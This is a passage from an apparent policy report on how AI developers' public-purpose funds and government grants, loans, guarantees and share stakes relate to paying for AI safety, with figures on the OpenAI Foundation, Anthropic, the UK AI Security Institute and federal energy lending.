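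The OpenAI Foundation comes closest to an independent trust. It owns its shares outright, and OpenAI's managers cannot take them back. Its main weakness is that its board still overlaps with the company's. OpenAI promised to move a second director off the company's board within a year of the reorganisation, which would reduce the overlap slightly.

Anthropic's fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, one of the weaker forms of separation, which is odd for the developer that talks most about safety. Anthropic could strengthen the fund by giving the shares to an independent trust with the same broad purpose. Shareholders would then bear the cost immediately, and Anthropic could no longer reverse the decision, which is the purpose of ring-fencing.

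### Whether this is money for safety

Both funds hold safety-relevant capital as this report defines it, because they reserve assets for public purposes, but they should not be counted as money available for making AI safer. Together they were worth roughly $240 billion at the dates used here. The only published total for resilience work is the Foundation's $130 million, which is about 0.05% of their combined value and includes research on AI and children.

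Anthropic's own explanation supports this view. According to Business Today, the company says that its safety and interpretability research benefits the public but also has commercial value, and so belongs inside the business. It created the fund for other projects. A large donation from the fund to retrain workers would therefore not add to Anthropic's spending on alignment, which is part of its research budget.

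Zaremba gives the best defense of such funds. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good future depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that he now considers alignment only one part of the problem. He compares AI to electricity, which started fires and killed people in its first decades. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing laboratories made electricity safe, and not all of these came from power companies. Similarly, a hospital with good air cleaning is better protected from an engineered virus, whichever company's model helped design the virus.

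This argument is convincing for defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, which work even if a careless developer releases a dangerous model. It is a much weaker reason to count Alzheimer's research or local journalism as safety spending, though both may be excellent uses of money. A fund could avoid the confusion by publishing separate totals for safety, health, jobs and community grants.

Grants are also only part of a developer's effect on the public. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on the financial side, but that whether the product itself serves humanity is equally important. A model that caused a disaster could easily do more harm than either fund could repair.

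### A fund that falls with its sponsor

Such a disaster would also shrink the fund just when people most needed its money. American nuclear rules avoid the same problem by barring many reactor owners from investing decommissioning money in their own shares.

If AI replaces large numbers of workers, the leading developers will probably be earning enormous profits, so a fund that owns their shares will be worth the most when displaced workers most need support. Shares are therefore a good way to save for job losses, though a bad way to save for accidents. Anthropic presents its fund mainly as a response to changes in work, so its choice of shares is more reasonable than it first appears.

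Defenders can add that even after a 90% fall in the share price, Anthropic's fund would still have $7.5 billion, or 750 times what the AI Safety Fund started with. But Anthropic's fund might be unable to sell its shares at that price, because other investors would be trying to sell at the same time.

A fund can reduce the danger by selling some shares early and buying safer assets, such as government bonds. The table compares keeping all of Anthropic's 5% with selling half of it at $83, leaving out interest and the cost of selling.

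| Anthropic's share price | Fund keeps all its shares | Fund sells half at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles to $166 | $150 billion | $112.5 billion |
| Stays at $83 | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| Halves to $41.50 | $37.5 billion | $56.3 billion |
| Falls to zero | Nothing | $37.5 billion |

The sale would have to be gradual because half the fund is worth nearly half as much as Anthropic's entire listing, and selling that many shares at once would push the price down. Investors might also read a quick sale as a sign that insiders expected trouble.

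Selling shares would also reduce a conflict of interest for the OpenAI Foundation, which supervises OpenAI and depends on it for its wealth. If the Foundation's safety committee stopped a release and the share price fell by 10%, the stake reported in its tax filing would lose about $14 billion, or 14 times what the Foundation approved in grants in 2026. The company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions, but a Foundation director could sincerely believe that $14 billion would cure diseases and that the mission therefore favours the release.

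With half of its stake in other assets, the Foundation would lose $7 billion instead. It could sell those shares without giving up any control, because its power to appoint and replace OpenAI's directors comes from special rights that do not depend on how many shares it owns. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 would give it a market to sell them in.

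## Government money and guarantees

In July 2026 OpenAI was also in talks to give the US government a 5% stake, worth nearly $43 billion at the company's March valuation, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. The gift would bring the company no cash, whereas public-backed finance usually does. Such finance is money that a government gives, lends or invests, or private money that costs less because a government carries some of the risk.

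Governments can pay for safety research that developers have little reason to do. They can also demand something in return for taking on a company's losses. But a company has less reason to avoid losses if it expects taxpayers to cover them.

### Who bears the loss

| Form of support | Who loses if the company or project fails | What the state can require |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Taxpayers, who never expected the money back | Milestones before each payment, and repayment if the company breaks the terms |
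| Loan | Taxpayers, for whatever the borrower and its assets cannot repay | Security, inspections and limits on what the borrower does |
| Guarantee | Taxpayers, who repay the private lender | The same terms as a loan, plus a fee |
| Tax credit | Taxpayers, who give up the revenue even if the project succeeds | Only what the tax law says, for every company alike |
| Share stake | The state, alongside other shareholders | Board seats, a veto or a right to more shares |
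| Purchase | The state, if it pays in advance | Tests, specifications and terms of use |
| State-owned investment fund | The fund and the country behind it | Whatever the fund negotiates |
| Unstated expectation of rescue | Taxpayers if the government steps in, lenders if it does not | Nothing in advance |

Since the early 1990s, US federal agencies have had to budget for the losses they expect on loans and guarantees. An agency that guarantees $10 billion of debt and expects to lose 5% of it must get $500 million from Congress or from fees the borrower pays. Agencies don't budget for a company rescue that people expect but the government hasn't guaranteed, and the company pays no fee for it.

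### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the company was looking to banks, private equity and "maybe even governmental" sources to help pay for chips. Asked to explain, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make the financing possible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*. She said a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and raise the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's price that lenders will lend.

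The second effect can be much larger than the first. Suppose lenders will lend $70 for every $100 of chips, so a developer with $30 billion of its own can buy $100 billion worth. If a guarantee leads them to lend $90, the same $30 billion buys $300 billion of chips. If the developer then fails and the chips sell for half their price, lenders would be owed $270 billion and recover $150 billion. Taxpayers would pay the other $120 billion. Without the guarantee, the lenders would have lost $20 billion.

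Friar withdrew the remark the same day. In a post quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she wrote that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. She said she had meant that government and industry both had to help expand the country's industrial capacity.

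David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded on 6 November by writing, "There will be no federal bailout for AI," according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. The next day, anonymous officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

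Sam Altman said OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States but had not sought any for its own data centres. The distinction makes some sense, because a chip factory can supply every developer, while a guarantee for OpenAI's data centres would mainly help OpenAI. But in a letter to the White House a week before the interview, the company had asked for other public help with data centres, proposing to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. The credit would be worth up to $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data centre, and the amount would not depend on how careful the developer was.

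No federal guarantee for a developer's data centres is publicly known as of December 2026. By that summer, discussion in Washington had moved from debt to shares.

### Shares for the state

In early June, senior officials held preliminary talks with AI companies about the companies voluntarily giving up shares, according to Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. The returns could pay for public purposes, such as a dividend to every household. Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in 2025. He later proposed that every large American developer put 5% of its shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a yearly dividend. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted 50%, according to *U.S. officials discuss taking financial stakes in AI industry*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint.

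Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company by July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). SAN notes that the fund would probably need an act of Congress. By October, the government had announced 43 deals for shares or share rights in other companies, for about $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The deals cover fields including chips, minerals and quantum computing. No federal stake in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI is publicly known.

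Canada has gone further with a smaller developer, agreeing in October 2026 to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Toronto-based Cohere, in stages. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* reports that Cohere must regularly tell the government about the jobs and investments it creates in Canada. The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the deal gave Canadians "a seat at the table". The published terms do not mention safety.

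Some of the American deals show what a state shareholder could ask for. When the government bought nearly 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, it also got the right to buy another 5% if Intel gave up majority control of its chip factories. It also holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. A government could seek similar terms from an AI developer, such as the right to buy extra shares cheaply if the company abolished its safety committee, or a veto over the sale of model weights to a foreign buyer.

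*US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) quotes critics who object that the government would be both shareholder and regulator. The OpenAI Foundation already has a similar conflict, because stopping a release could reduce the value of its shares. Such drops can be large, as when the government's holding in Intel fell from a high of $61 billion to roughly $41 billion. A golden share with no claim on profits would avoid the conflict, much like the share Anthropic's trust uses to choose directors.

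### Foreign governments as investors

Foreign states own parts of the leading developers through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings. MGX, a technology investor backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's October 2024 round. Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic in September 2025, and Singapore's GIC and the American firm Coatue led the company's $30 billion round in February 2026. Funds from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi backed xAI before SpaceX acquired it and exchanged its shares for SpaceX shares.

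If these investments fail, the countries that own the funds bear the loss. The funds can wait longer than most investors because many have no fixed date for returning money. Their influence comes mainly from developers' hope that they will invest again. In a message to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025, Dario Amodei acknowledged that Gulf money would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. He wanted purely financial investors who would gain no leverage. Anthropic's share structure now gives outside holders little voting power, and its listing has made it less dependent on any one fund.

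### Public money for safety research

Britain funds the AI Security Institute, the best-known public body that tests advanced models. The technology department, DSIT (2025), planned a budget of £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four. The £240 million quoted by Civil Service World's *Spending Review* and others is the total for those four years. In October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, that would raise the budget to £100 million a year.

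The American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*. Even the British institute's £60 million (about $80 million) is less than Anthropic, one of the companies it tests, spent on running its business in an average day in 2026. DSIT reports that the institute has still tested more than 30 models and hired over 100 technical staff. It gets access to unreleased models through agreements with the developers, who could withdraw their cooperation.

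The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives researchers outside the companies between £50,000 and £1 million each. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, more than three times what the AI Safety Fund started with. The state shares the funding with OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million (about a fifth), and with Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several charities and the Canadian and Australian governments. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, its grant was $7.5 million.

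More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round, and 60 won grants averaging about £450,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Among the recipients, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI agents under control, and physicists at Stanford want to make the results of training easier to predict. A company under pressure to ship products might not pay for research this far from its current models.

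Because a public body chooses the projects, the research is somewhat independent of the developers who fund it. Expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals. The project's advisers include Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and a scientist from Google DeepMind, but also Buck Shlegeris, who runs the independent safety group Redwood Research.

Public money may not be steady, though. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round of Alignment Project grants that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute now tells applicants on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. DSIT also describes its multi-year budgets as a guide and keeps the right to move money away from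 programmes that do not meet its expectations. By the tests for ring-fencing, this money is only earmarked, like most developers' own safety budgets.

Governments also pay for computers for researchers to use. Britain plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold and to spend up to £500 million on a unit that supports domestic AI companies. The European Union's AI Factories offer startups and scientists time on public supercomputers, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for much larger sites. These programmes exist mainly to build up local industry and science. They help safety research when its scientists get enough time on the machines, so Britain promised its safety institute priority access when it set up the institute in 2023.

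### What developers give to governments

Developers are also giving resources to governments. The Genesis Mission, an American programme to use AI in scientific research, began in November 2025. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to it, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). In October 2026, 11 companies promised another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion and AMD $500 million, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. OpenAI promised $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each.

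Anthropic will give its share over three years as access to Claude, credits and technical help for more than 15 agencies, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. Such a gift can cost much less than its stated value. Anthropic's costs are about 15 cents per dollar of sales, so $150 million of credits might take only about $22 million of computing. But if the company turned away paying customers to serve the agencies, it would give up closer to the full $150 million.

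Britain made a similar arrangement for its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for biological threats. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits. The lab's work directly concerns safety, as does the OpenAI Foundation's grant for detecting outbreaks, while Genesis projects on fusion or drug discovery serve wider public purposes.

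Anthropic's involvement in Genesis shows how quickly politics can change a developer's relationship with the government. It was among the first companies in the programme. In February 2026 it refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company sued. By March the Department of Energy was reviewing all its uses of Claude, and Anthropic was no longer on the Genesis website's list of partners, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. Seven months later it was back as a donor. Federal contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so refusing was much easier for it than it would have been for a developer that depended on public money.

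### A federal loan beside a private one

The largest sums governments put behind AI go to the electricity supply. According to Mondaq's *DOE’s New Strategic Plan Sets An Expansive Course For Energy Dominance Financing*, the Energy Department's lending office can lend or guarantee more than $300 billion, and its reasons for doing so include winning the AI race. In November 2025 the office lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. In July 2026 it lent the utility AEP Texas $3.26 billion for about 100 power line projects (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*).

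On 27 October 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) offered Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, up to $5 billion to raise the output of eight of them. Google and Amazon have signed 20-year contracts that support most of the work, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026). On 26 October, banks and Blackstone announced North Star, the $63 billion vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic. Both deals depend on long contracts with AI companies, but the government and private lenders work very differently.

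| | Federal offer to Constellation | North Star |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capital | Usually a little above the government's own borrowing rate, plus a charge for risk | Over 10% on half of the junior debt; senior rate not published |
| Time horizon | Decades | Probably about five years, like Anthropic's other Broadcom leases |
| Disclosure | The department named the plants, the ceiling and the kinds of conditions | The lenders announced the total; many details came from the press and Anthropic's prospectus |
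| Conditions | Technical, legal, environmental and financial, before any money moves | Rent, a claim on the chips and Broadcom's guarantee |
| Enforcement | The department can refuse to pay, and Congress can investigate | Lenders can sell the chips and claim from Broadcom |
| Exposure to politics | High | Low |

The public loan is cheaper because taxpayers accept a risk and charge less for it than a private lender would. If the government had guaranteed all $18 billion of North Star's junior debt and cut the interest rate from 10% to 5%, the vehicle would save $900 million a year. If Anthropic then defaulted with the whole amount outstanding and the lenders recovered 40% from the chips, taxpayers would lose $10.8 billion, equal to 12 years of savings.

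Politics can change a loan's purpose as well as its price. In January 2025, under President Biden, the department offered two utilities owned by Alliant Energy about $3 billion for clean power and batteries. The deal had grown to $5.1 billion when it closed in October 2026, and the department listed new gas-fired plants first, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE closes $5.1 billion loan package for Alliant Energy* (2026). A later administration could likewise drop a safety condition that depended on its predecessor's goodwill.

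Neither deal is known to contain a condition about the safety of AI models. But the federal loan has environmental conditions, which protect people outside the deal. Private lenders seldom ask for protections that do not help them get repaid, so public loans are a more promising place for a safety condition.

### Conditions and expected rescues

Governments have sometimes used finance to change how companies behave. When General Motors needed a rescue in 2009, the Obama administration forced out its chief executive and demanded a new business plan before lending more. The company had to agree because nobody else would lend to it. Anthropic has about $237 billion in cash after its listing, so it could decline government money that came with unwelcome terms.

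Conditions also tend to weaken once the money has been paid out. Solyndra, a solar company, received a federal loan of $535 million under a 2009 guarantee. When it ran short of cash, the Energy Department let private investors put in another $75 million that would be repaid before taxpayers. Solyndra still went bankrupt in 2011, and the government lost most of its money. In the Intel deal, officials traded profit-sharing and repayment rights attached to earlier grants for a valuable stake in the company.

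The same office lent Tesla $465 million in 2010, and the company repaid it nine years early. The loan programme has lost only a small fraction of what it lent, so Solyndra was not typical. But after Tesla repaid the loan, its shareholders got the gains. This helps explain why politicians now prefer taking shares in companies, although owning shares gives the government more reason to want fast growth.

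Better statistical evidence supports the argument about expected rescue. In 2001 Germany agreed with the European Commission to end state guarantees for its public savings banks. Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler found that the banks then cut off their riskiest borrowers, which suggests that the guarantees had encouraged them to take more risk. Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura studied American banks that received government capital in the 2008 crisis. These banks moved into riskier loans and securities, yet their official capital ratios improved because the new risks fell within categories that the rules treated alike. A developer with safety conditions in its loan could similarly pass the agreed tests while taking more risk on everything else.

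A government's promise not to rescue anyone is hard to believe when a collapse threatens the whole economy. In September 2008 American officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Sacks's point that others would replace a failed developer is reasonable if one company is badly run, but much weaker if demand for AI falls everywhere, since developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners would all be in trouble together. The government might then save the lenders and suppliers while letting the developers' shareholders lose everything.

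Lenders do not seem to be counting on a rescue yet. North Star's junior lenders demanded more than 10%, and the banks pressed Broadcom for further assurances, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected the government to step in. This could change as more pension funds and insurers buy AI debt, or if the government became a large shareholder. The Wall Street Journal article in Mint suggests that federal stakes could be seen as approval from the companies' regulators.

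The banking evidence concerns financial risk, and a developer that borrows too much does not necessarily release dangerous models. But cheap debt lets a developer build faster, and an expected rescue creates the same moral hazard as insurance without inspections. Governments have so far made little use of finance to encourage caution. In the week of the share talks in June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release. The tests are voluntary, and the order attaches no money to them.

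Canada could try a stronger version with Cohere, because it is paying the company in stages and has its own AI safety institute. Each payment could depend on the institute's tests as well as on reports about jobs. The government would have to agree on the tests before it paid the first instalment, and publish the results so that a later minister could not quietly waive the tests.
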